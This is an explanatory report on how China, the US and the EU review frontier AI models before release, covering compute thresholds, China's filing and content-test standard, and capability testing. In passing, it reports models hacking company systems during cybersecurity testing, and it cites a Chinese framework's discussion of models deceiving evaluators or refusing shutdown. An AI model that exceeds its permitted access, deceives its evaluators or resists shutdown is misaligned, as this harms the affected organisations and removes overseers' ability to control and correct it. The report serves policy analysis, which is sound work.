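# Government review of frontier AI models before release in China and the United States

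## What can a government review, and at what stage?

In a government review of a frontier AI model, state officials or a body working for them examine the model, usually before the public can use it. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability developers have reached. The same model may write prose, program computers and operate software for a user, and other companies build products on it. Governments took an interest because some of these skills help attackers as well as ordinary users. For example, a model that finds flaws in computer code can help a company repair them or an intruder exploit them. Officials have similar worries about biology and chemistry.

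Four government bodies matter most in China and the United States. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), runs a filing system in which a provider submits documents on a public AI service and receives a filing number. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers controls on technology exports. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models by agreement with their developers, and the consultancy EY notes that several leading companies agreed in May 2026 to give it access before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, leads the group charged with designing a voluntary federal review under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. The policy consultant Michelle De Mooy criticises this review in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (2026).

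### From the plan to the download

The stage of a model's development determines what any of these bodies can learn or prevent. Suppose a company plans a language model with 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training sets the values of these numbers, which are called the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

The company reserves chips, electricity and data months before training begins. A reviewer has no model to test at this stage, but can read the plan to learn how many chips and how much data the company will use, and what protection it has against theft. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) rely on developers being able to estimate roughly how large a training run will be, because they allocate computing power in advance. A government could forbid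 the run at this point or attach conditions to it, but it would have to act on a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

During the training run, which takes weeks or months, software feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, compares its predictions with the real continuation and adjusts its weights. Engineers save copies along the way, and a reviewer with access could test them, though an unfinished copy is a poor guide to the finished model. A reviewer could more easily check how much computation the run has used so far, how secure the data centre is and who can access the weights. The state can still interrupt the run or order better security.

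After the large training run, the company trains the model further. It may, for instance, reward the model for solving tasks or train it on examples from one field. Some of these steps need little computation, but De Mooy points out that they change what the model can do. Results from tests done before this further training may be out of date by the time the company has a product.

Before release, the company's own staff, and often its software agents, start to use the model. This is the first stage at which a reviewer can examine something close to the finished version. The model can already cause harm, even though no customer has used it. According to the *Financial Express* article *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity testing, days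 after OpenAI disclosed an attack by one of its agents, also during testing. A rule about when a company may release a model does not govern what the model does in the company's test environment. EU law does cover some internal use. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that uses a model internally counts as having placed it on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the Union.

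When a company launches a model as an online service, customers send requests to the company's servers, and the model's weights stay there. At this stage, a reviewer can examine everything customers will use, including the filters around the model. Officials can delay the launch or limit it to selected customers. They can also correct a mistake after launch, because the company can switch the service off.

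Once a company publishes a model's weights, a government can no longer withdraw the model. Anyone can download it, run it on private hardware and train it to stop refusing requests. An authority could order the company to take down its download page, but copies already made would remain in use. The last effective review of an open-weight model therefore comes before publication, even if the company has run the same model as an online service for months without trouble.

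### What the reviewer examines

Officials can review a model's answers, its dangerous capabilities, or its training. In a content review, they check whether the answers are lawful and politically acceptable, which they can do by sending the model questions and reading the replies. In a dangerous-capability test, they measure whether the model can materially help with cyberattacks or weapons, or act outside human control. For example, a tester might ask it to find an unknown flaw in a program and write code that exploits the flaw, then check whether the code works. Oversight of training covers the size of the run, the security of the weights, the model's behavior during training, and the developer's reasons for continuing.

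Passing one kind of review is weak evidence about the others. The invented model might pass a content review by declining every politically sensitive question, and still be able to plan an intrusion into a hospital network. A much weaker model with no dangerous skills could fail the same review over a remark about a political leader. Neither questions nor hacking exercises would reveal that the developer had left the weights on a badly protected server during training. Evidence that a country already vets its frontier models therefore has to show whether officials examined content, capabilities or training, because the claim can be true of content and false of either of the others.

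The line between testing for dangerous capabilities and reviewing what a model writes is less clear in some laws. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the systemic risks that developers must address in the EU, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence and loss of control, which all belong to dangerous-capability testing. It also lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which require a tester to read what the model writes.

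### How far the state can intervene

Governments also differ in what they may do with their findings. In rising order of strength, the forms of involvement are these:

- Notification: the developer tells the state about a model or a planned run and carries on with its work.
- Access for testing: government experts use the model before release and report what they find, while the developer keeps the decision.
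- Negotiated delay: officials persuade the developer to wait, or to begin with a small group of customers, without a formal order.
- Approval with a deadline: the developer must wait for a decision, but only until a fixed date, after which it may release the model.
- Licence: the developer may not act without permission, however long the authority takes.

If an authority misses an approval deadline, the developer can release the model, whereas under a licensing system the developer must wait until the licence is granted. De Mooy wants any American review to allow release by default when its time runs out. She also wants it to end in one of a few defined outcomes with written reasons, so that officials who want a longer restriction have to name the law that allows it. Executive Order 14409 is much less compulsory. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, from the Congressional Research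 Service, describes the order's cybersecurity provisions as an expansion of voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing or mandatory clearance.

Negotiated delay is the hardest of these forms for outsiders to observe. It may leave no published decision, and they cannot easily tell whether a company is waiting because it fears an export order or because its own tests went badly.

### Measuring a training run

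A rule for frontier models needs some way of telling a developer whether it applies. Several governments use the amount of computation in the training run. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and a common approximation is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass through the network, which makes two operations. The backward pass, in which the software works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, which adds four.

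The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while President Biden's 2023 order and China's export controls use 10^26. Training the company's 400-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the lower threshold and about half of the higher one. Changes to the model's design can move it across either threshold.

| Version of the invented model | Parameters in the formula | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
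|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 400 billion | 20 trillion | 4.8 × 10^25 | yes | no |
| More data | 400 billion | 45 trillion | 1.08 × 10^26 | yes | yes |
| Mixture of experts | 40 billion active | 20 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | no | no |

The last row describes a mixture-of-experts model, a common design, that uses only a tenth of its parameters for any given token. The formula counts only these active parameters, as do the estimates in *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data. One real model in that paper, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token, so training it on 17 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 400 billion would give about 4 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold.

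The formula gives a rough estimate. A fuller count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) was 12% higher than the formula's estimate for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 and 20% higher for the largest. The European Commission accepts estimates within a margin of 30%. An error of that size would not change the result for the planned version of the invented model, but it would leave it unclear whether the version with more data falls above or below the 10^26 threshold.

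Officials can check a developer's declared computing total by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed actually used. With 20,000 chips, each running at half its peak of 989 trillion operations a second, the planned run would take about 56 days. An inspector who knows the chips and the dates can therefore notice, without access to the model, that a declared total is far too low.

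Which computation counts toward a model's total is a legal choice. The Commission counts the computation a developer uses to generate private training data, including samples it discards. It excludes safety testing and failed experiments. It also excludes the original training of a larger model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. Much of a distilled model's ability can therefore come from computation that isn't in its total.

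This is one reason few specialists treat training compute as a measure of danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes it as a less direct proxy for risk than capabilities, which are themselves an imperfect proxy. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) cites the objection that such thresholds may soon be obsolete, because better methods produce more capable models with the same compute. Thresholds are still practical because developers know how much compute they will use before training starts, when there is nothing else to measure, and can tell from that figure whether a duty applies. A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to review, but it is a bad basis for deciding which to stop.

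### Two reporting duties

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used compute in this way. Section 4.2, in the text of the Federal Register (2023), told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, powerful "dual-use" models. Until the department wrote its own technical definition, the line stood at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models that learned mainly from biological sequence data. Companies had to report:

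- training under way or in preparation, and how they protected it;
- who owned and held the weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, on subjects such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, enough to reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days at full speed, so the government would have known about the machines capable of such a run as well as the runs themselves. The reporting duty covered training and dangerous capabilities, but section 4.2 gave officials no power to approve a model or hold it back. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

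The European Union set a threshold ten times lower, and its rule is still in force. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". *Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. This duty also applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the Union and to developers of open-weight models. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, the developer should estimate the total training compute before the large run starts and notify the Commission if the estimate is above the threshold. The invented company, at 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would therefore be expected to notify the Commission before its model existed.

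The company's letter would state the figure and how it was calculated. The company could argue that its model is an exception and will pose no such risk, for example because forecasts place it well behind the leading models. It would carry the burden of proof, and its duties would continue while the Commission considered the argument. Planned safeguards are not grounds for exemption. Article 52 requires neither a waiting period nor approval, so training could begin on schedule.

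The duty to notify took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce it, and by May 2026 it had not given European testers access to a model. The Decoder reported that month, in *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. After four or five meetings with Anthropic, there was still no agreement on access to Mythos, the model behind much of that spring's alarm about cybersecurity.

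Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to request access to a model for evaluation, require a developer to reduce risks, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But the Commission calls technical talks with developers its first tool of choice in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Amendments to the EU AI Act that took effect in July postponed the rules for high-risk applications, but the duties of general-purpose model developers still apply, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

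The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*; others went to more than 30 companies that had published no adequate summary of their training data. In September, *EU-Kommission* (2026), on the trade site etailment, cited a report that the Commission was building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself.

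The threshold was becoming outdated by then. In April, Luca Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months. Reviewing the threshold was one of the Commission's priorities for the year, according to an internal note summarised in LexisNexis's *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but the Commission had not committed to a new figure when Bertuzzi wrote.

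## What must a Chinese company clear before it opens an AI service to the public?

China's rules for public AI services apply based on who will use the product, regardless of how much compute it took to train the model. The main text is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other central ministries and agencies issued on 10 July 2023. It took effect on 15 August 2023 and still applies.

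Article 2 of the Measures covers services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. This includes services people reach through a chat window and those they reach through a programmable interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another company's model. Article 9 gives the provider the legal responsibility of a producer of online content, so the law treats a chatbot company much like a publisher.

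The exemptions fit this approach because they cover uses of AI that publish nothing to the mainland public. Companies, universities and research institutes may develop and use generative AI without filing, as long as they do not offer it to that public. A laboratory can therefore train and test a model, a Chinese company can serve customers who are all abroad, and an employer can give its staff a question-answering tool on a closed internal system. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a 2026 legal guide for companies, puts such internal tools outside the Measures in principle, though data-protection law still applies to them.

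For frontier models these exemptions are wide. A developer could use its most capable model inside the company for a year to write code and run experiments, and the Measures would not require it to tell the CAC. The Measures are less clear about open-weight models, because the definition of a provider in Article 22 mentions programmable interfaces but not the publication of weights. According to Mondaq, a company that runs an unfiled open-source model on its own servers and offers it to the public has to file. On this reading, a model's weights may circulate before anyone files, unless another law, such as the export rules, prevents it.

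### Article 17 and the draft it replaced

Article 17 contains the two duties that matter for review before release. A provider must carry out a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and file its algorithm under rules China wrote for recommendation systems, the software that chooses which posts or products a user sees. Both duties apply only to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which roughly means services that could shape what people think or help people organise.

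Officials read this category broadly, though it sounds narrow. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that the category includes all the usual chatbots and image generators open to the public. People in the industry also told Bit Wise that some products for business customers had to go through the procedure.

Article 17 does not explicitly require a company to finish either step before launch. The recommendation rules, in force since March 2022, allow a provider to file within ten working days after its service starts. Someone who read only the law would expect a company to launch first and file soon afterward.

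The draft that the CAC published for comment in April 2023 was much clearer. Article 6 required every provider to submit a security assessment to the CAC before it served the public, according to the translation in AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. The law blog Inside Privacy's *China Proposes Draft Measures to Regulate Generative AI* describes this as an application to the regulator. The final text omits the word "before" and the submission to the CAC, and it limits the duty to services that could influence opinion or mobilise people.

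The government softened other parts as well. The draft gave providers three months to prevent a model from producing the same forbidden content again. The final version drops that limit, and its Article 14 requires providers to stop the content promptly, correct the model, for instance through further training, and report the matter. The exemption for work that never reaches the public became explicit only in the final text, according to Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead*. The law firm Han Kun (2023) saw greater tolerance for immature services and more emphasis on innovation.

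Officials later built a procedure that was stricter than the final text. Commentators who had compared that text with the earlier one could reasonably have concluded that China had dropped the requirement for approval before launch.

### How a filing works

Suppose the company with the 400-billion-parameter model wants to open a chatbot to the Chinese public. Because it trained its own model, it needs a full filing (*bei'an*). If the chatbot only called another company's model through an API, and that model already had a filing number, the local internet regulator would just register the chatbot. This registration (*dengji*) is less demanding than a filing because the owner of the underlying model has already explained its data and safeguards.

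A company that writes instructions for a filed model, connects it to a collection of documents or fixes the format of its answers still counts as only a user of that model, according to Mondaq. If the company trains the model further and ends up with a model it controls independently, it may need its own filing. No public rule sets how much further training requires one. Officials may consider whether the weights have changed, whether the model can do substantially different things and who is responsible for the output.

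The company then normally starts with the older algorithm filing. A guide for local businesses, the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists four documents: a signed commitment, a description of how the company assigns responsibility for its algorithms, a self-assessment of their security, and the information the regulator will publish. The lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise considered this step largely a formality.

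The second filing is harder, and China introduced it only for generative AI. Lawyers call it the large-model filing, a name that the CAC itself did not use when Bit Wise wrote. The company tests its own model and sends in the results with several attachments:

- a report on its security self-assessment;
- the agreement that users will accept;
- the rules by which its staff label training data;
- the list of keywords that it blocks;
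- the questions with which it tested the model.

The company sends the papers to its provincial internet regulator, along with test accounts that let officials use the chatbot before the public can. If the officials dislike its behaviour, the company trains the model further and they test it again. According to the Guangzhou guide, the provincial office passes the filing to the central CAC, which publishes the model's filing number in a list on its website once the model has passed.

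Several of Bit Wise's sources described provincial offices that ran their own tests, while others described offices that only forwarded documents. They also disagreed about whether the company starts the large-model filing or waits until the CAC asks for it. The author suspects that practice differs by province but could not confirm this.

After launch, the company must display the model's name and filing number prominently in the product. It must also report illegal content it discovers and explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors who ask. Article 17 covers changes to a filing, and according to Mondaq, the company may need to change its filing if it makes a major change to the product's functions, the source of its model or the way it provides the service.

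The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice of completed filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), mentions only one changed filing for September and October 2026, when more than 1,100 services were already on the regulator's list. Developers update their models far more often than that, so most updates must go ahead without a published change to the filing. What the state knows about a new version then depends on the company's own tests or on informal contact.

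### The test rules

The company can base its self-assessment on a published standard. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). It directed providers to assess their services by its methods and to submit the report when they filed. Its successor is the national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), which the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued in April 2025. It took effect on 1 November. A translator's note confirms that the drafters based it on the 2024 document, and the new standard's introduction lists filing, registration and testing among its uses.

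State research institutes wrote the standard together with companies that have to meet it, among them Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and MiniMax.

Its core is a list of 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of what China calls the core socialist values, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, harm to the national image, extremism, pornography and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and the misuse of personal data. The last two, inaccurate and useless answers, apply mainly to sensitive services like medical advice or psychological counselling.

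The review begins with the training data. Before a company collects text from a website or other source, it must check a sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, the company may not collect from that source. After collection, it must check again, exclude any source that exceeds the same limit, and filter everything that remains.

To test the model's answers, the company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all the languages and media that the service offers. Each of the 17 political and discrimination risks needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 risks needs at least 20. These minimums total 1,130 questions, so the company can distribute the remaining 870 as it chooses. It should update the bank at least once a month, and its list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords once a week.

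Two more question banks, each with at least 500 questions, test when the model refuses. The model must decline the questions in the first bank, which are plainly extreme or try to draw out illegal content. The second bank covers subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age and health, and the model must answer these questions. A company therefore can't pass by having its model decline every sensitive question.

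| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data of each kind | 98% acceptable |
| Answers, read by people | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Answers, scanned by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must decline | 300 questions | declines at least 95% |
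| Questions the model must answer | 300 questions | declines at most 5% |

Only the 90% mark is in the main body of the standard. The other marks in the table come from an appendix of reference methods, under which a company has to meet each mark in a group separately. The letters GB/T mean that the whole standard is recommended, not mandatory. It matters because officials can measure a company against it during the filing.

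The 90% mark applies to the model's own output, before any other software processes it. A company can add filters that block a poorly trained model's forbidden answers before they reach the user, but these filters do not improve the model's result on this test.

### One model passes and one fails

The company has prepared two versions of its chatbot. The engineers trained the first to discuss political and historical subjects in approved terms and to decline open provocation. The second is more cautious, and declines almost anything that mentions the Communist Party, an ethnic minority or a national hero. The training data of both versions are in order. Their results, which are invented like the company, might look like this:

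| Test | Limit | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers to 1,000 questions, counted by people | at most 100 | 62 | 18 |
| Bad answers to 1,000 questions, counted by software | at most 100 | 71 | 25 |
| Refusals among 300 questions it must decline | at least 285 | 291 | 299 |
| Refusals among 300 questions it must answer | at most 15 | 9 | 40 |
| Result | | passes | fails |

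The second version gives fewer bad answers and is better at recognising provocation. It fails because it declines 40 harmless questions, or 13%, including some about dates that every Chinese schoolchild has to learn. The engineers will have to make it refuse less often, which will probably increase the number of bad answers.

The first version passes with 62 bad answers in a thousand, and would still have passed with 100. The marks are also averages, which can hide a serious weakness. If the bank has 2,000 questions and only the minimum of 50 concern separatism, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model that gave the worst possible answer to all 25 would lose 2.5 percentage points. It could do the same on two more subjects and still pass with 92.5%, if all its other answers were acceptable, because the standard sets no separate pass mark for each risk.

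Chance also affects the results, especially in the smaller tests. A model that would wrongly decline 6% of all harmless questions exceeds the limit, but it would still pass more than one time in four on a random sample of 300. The company also writes the questions, chooses the sample and can repeat the test in private. A good report therefore shows that the company knows what the state wants and has trained its model accordingly. Officials have to question the model themselves to get independent evidence.

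### What officials do with the model

Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through filings. They described repeated cycles in which the authorities tested a model directly and the company adjusted it, until the CAC was satisfied. Some had heard that the CAC paid outside agencies to do the testing, though Bit Wise could not find out which ones. The Bit Wise article is the most detailed account of the procedure from people who have taken part in it.

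No official document states what the testers ask. All the insiders expected content safety to come first. This fits the attachments, since a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions are mainly useful for finding out what a chatbot will write.

Bit Wise gives no typical duration for the process, which was poorly formalised when the lawyers described it. A company could have a different experience from one that had filed three months earlier. According to Bit Wise, some companies might be caught in the cycle of tests and corrections for a long time. Companies could respond by selling to businesses instead of consumers, or by launching abroad while they waited for a result at home.

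Refusals are even harder to count, because the CAC publishes only successful filings. One lawyer argued that a company cannot really fail, because it adjusts its model and tries again. In this view, what would be a rejection elsewhere appears in China only as a delay. In May 2024 the Chinese technology news site 36Kr counted 305 models in the country, about 45% of which had completed a filing. The rest had not necessarily failed, since research institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to open them to the public.

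The CAC was short of capacity in 2024. One lawyer said it was struggling with the number of filings and considering whether to reserve the thorough procedure for high-risk models. That August, its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process and reduce its cost for companies.

Bit Wise's sources said the CAC stays in contact with providers after launch, much as it has long done with social media platforms. When a model changes every few weeks, officials may learn more from this contact than from the original file.

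### How many services have filed

The number of filings has grown quickly since these interviews. Bit Wise gives a total of 190 for August 2024. By the end of the year the total was 302, including 238 new filings in 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. It was 346 on 31 March 2025, a figure that the regulator announced the following week and that is often quoted for April. China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) names DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot among the services on the list. Companies completed 446 filings in all of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

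Mondaq gives a total of 868 filed generative AI services for April 2026. Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) indirectly confirms this figure, since it reports the regulator's next announcement of 120 new filings in May and June and a total of 988. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports another 124 filings in July and August. The most recent notice is the CAC's own, dated 20 November.

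| Date | Services with a filing | Applications with a local registration | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 | Digital Policy Alert |
| 31 March 2025 | 346 | | China Daily |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 | Mondaq |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 | Yicai |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | Yicai |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

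In September and October 2026 the CAC completed 133 filings, or about two a day. Three were for services that run on the phone itself, and one was for a chatbot that imitates a human companion.

The totals are a poor measure of how many frontier models China has. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that they equal neither the number of models nor the number of companies. The list includes any generative service that needs its own filing, however weak its model, so a simple image generator counts as much as the strongest model in the country. A reviewer who has to handle two services a day, nearly all far from the frontier, is also unlikely to spend weeks on each.

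### What happens without a filing

A provider that breaks the Measures faces penalties under China's laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where these laws have no penalty for the breach, Article 21 lets the authorities issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order it to correct the fault by a deadline. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. Article 20 provides for technical measures against services from abroad that break the rules, which in practice means the authorities can have those services blocked.

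App stores began to exclude products before the Measures took effect. The lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023) report in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that on 31 July 2023 a leading store announced it was removing nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT. The store told the developers that they lacked the licences required to operate in China, including one from the industry ministry. It relied on earlier rules for synthetic media, so the removals were not a penalty under Article 17, but they show how a missing permit could keep an app from Chinese users.

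In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against abuses of AI and made missing filings and registrations one of the main targets of its first phase. Mondaq reports that in that phase the authorities took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, software agents and other AI products and about 26,000 user accounts. They also removed more than six million pieces of illegal content. These totals cover every kind of abuse in the campaign, so they don't show how many products had only failed to file.

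Mondaq also describes an unnamed company that had built a question-and-answer function on another firm's filed model and thought that firm's filing was enough. Local inspectors made it complete the procedure for its own product. The usual outcome is probably an order to correct the paperwork, with suspension threatened if the company doesn't comply.

### Registration or licence?

Experts disagree about whether this process amounts to registration or licensing. Bit Wise quotes two of them. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, writes that, according to lawyers, many AI firms now only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and do not need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan, who studies China's AI policy, writes that regulators began to treat registration more like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety.

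The law supports Zhang's reading. Article 17 refers to filing and does not give the CAC power to refuse. Article 23 separately requires administrative permits, but only where another law does, which suggests that the drafters knew the difference and chose the weaker form. The government had also just removed the explicit duty to submit an assessment before launch. Part of the disagreement may arise because there are several procedures. The old algorithm filing is close to a formality, and a product built on someone else's filed model needs only a local registration. A lawyer whose clients mostly use these routes would see little that resembles a licence.

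The interviews support Sheehan's account of what happens to a company with its own model. An official who can test a chatbot, ask for changes and withhold its number until he is satisfied has the power of a licensing authority, whatever the law calls it. The lack of a formal rejection makes little difference to the company. Delay may even be worse, because the company has no decision to challenge.

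Later sources support this reading but don't settle it. The Guangzhou guide calls the procedure a filing for launch and says the CAC publishes a number only after the model has passed. In 2026, Mondaq listed filing among the duties a company must fulfil before its product goes online, and that year's campaign made it riskier to operate without a number. But the counts show that companies now obtain numbers routinely, and the latest evidence that officials question the models themselves is from 2024. Officials may have become less thorough as the number of filings grew, or may have left more of the work to the companies and their standard tests.

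On balance, the filing works as a licence for a public service that runs on the company's own model, though officials seem to grant it readily to companies that cooperate. For an application that uses an already filed model, the process is more like a registration. Bit Wise similarly concludes that regulators get access before launch and can keep a product offline if they are dissatisfied with its content or other safety issues.

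A filing number for a Chinese chatbot is good evidence that the state reviewed the service's content before the public could use it. The review covers the model's training data as well as its answers. But none of the standard's 31 risks is a dangerous capability, and the standard includes no measure of the size of the training run.

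## Do Chinese authorities test for dangerous capabilities or oversee training runs?

Chinese officials can keep a chatbot offline until its answers satisfy them, and at least one analyst, Collin Hogue-Spears, concludes from this that China already has a release review for frontier models. In *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, he compares how the Chinese and US governments deal with models like Anthropic's Mythos, whose skill at cyberattacks makes them a national security concern. He says Washington assembled its controls within a month in June 2026, while China had published its own in the 2023 Interim Measures. He mentions that Baidu released its chatbot Ernie Bot 16 days after the Measures took effect, and argues that published requirements help prepared companies launch faster.

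Hogue-Spears later narrows his claim, saying that Beijing would still have to add a test of dangerous capabilities. New standards would have to define which models officials review and what evidence developers file. The filing would also have to cover a model's cyber and autonomous skills, changes after further training, and who may use the model. He thinks this needs no new legal theory, and he may well be right, since officials who withhold a filing number over a chatbot's answers could also withhold one over its hacking skills. But these additions are the main parts of a capability review. His article is therefore evidence that China could start one quickly, and it gives no example of one that has taken place.

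Other observers doubt that the government looks at dangerous capabilities at all before a release. In *China's Mythos Moment*, published in July 2026, Aqib, of the ChinaTalk team, wrote that the Chinese government does not seem to monitor releases for cyber or biological capabilities. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, describes conversations at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that month. People close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice means security and control of information, and that the misuse of AI for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons gets comparatively little attention. An article in War on the Rocks likewise describes Chinese model safety as primarily about protecting the regime.

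Hogue-Spears and Aqib disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Hogue-Spears treats capability evaluation as a future addition, and Aqib sees no sign of it today. Both leave open whether any evaluation happens out of public view.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

Outsiders know that Chinese officials question chatbots about politics, and have not seen them test for anything more dangerous. Three explanations fit this:

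- No capability review: the authorities leave tests of cyber, biological and autonomous skills to the developers, who may or may not run them.
- Informal consultation: a developer with an unusually capable model tells officials before the release and waits if they object. No published rule requires this, and the officials depend largely on what the company tells them.
- Secret formal testing: a state body, perhaps in the security services, obtains unreleased models, runs its own tests and can stop a release.

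Each would leave different traces.

| What an outsider could look for | No capability review | Informal consultation | Secret formal testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release dates | Developers follow their own schedule | Occasional waits that nobody explains | Pauses before the strongest models, or strong models that never appear |
| What developers say | They mention only content rules | They mention calls and meetings with officials | They say nothing, though some staff may talk |
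| Who has the means to test | Researchers, on models they can already get | Companies, which pass on results | A state body with computers, experts and access to unreleased models |
| Best evidence against it | One documented test by officials | A strong model whose release surprised the regulators | Many strong models released without any pause |

Different explanations can also be true of different models. Officials might ignore most releases, talk to a company about its best model, and test a model only if it alarms them.

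### Binding rules and guidance

The published rules do not require developers to pass a capability test. The Interim Measures are binding, but the review under them concerns content and data. Newer documents discuss dangerous capabilities, but most of them are guidance.

The oldest is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which has had a new edition every September since 2024. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, even the first edition did not rule out that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. An expert commentary on the CAC's website later said the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival. Hogue-Spears notes that the 2025 edition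 also grades systems by intelligence and scale of use, and calls for human-controlled circuit breakers.

The cybersecurity standards committee TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026. It drafted the text under the CAC's guidance with research institutes and companies, including the CAC's own centre for data and technology, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Its preface says that AI has made cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale. The preface also describes signs that AI is beginning to speed up its own improvement, and raises the question of whether humans will be able to predict and control the result.

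A new appendix deals with agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The Korean news site OhmyNews compares its approach to the way a company manages staff: an agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, a human approves its riskiest actions, and the operator cancels the agent's credentials when retiring it. The site also reports that the framework discusses cases of models that deceived their evaluators or refused to shut down, risks that also concern Western testers.

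They have no power to make a developer follow it, however. Wen Yuheng, a law professor, said on a Chinese news programme that it is guidance rather than mandatory law, though regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies (华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). China's foreign ministry also spoke of recommendations (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*, 2026).

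A national standard could still incorporate parts of Framework 3.0, as one did with TC260's 2024 content requirements. Until then, a company can ignore the framework's advice on loss of control and still obtain its filing number.

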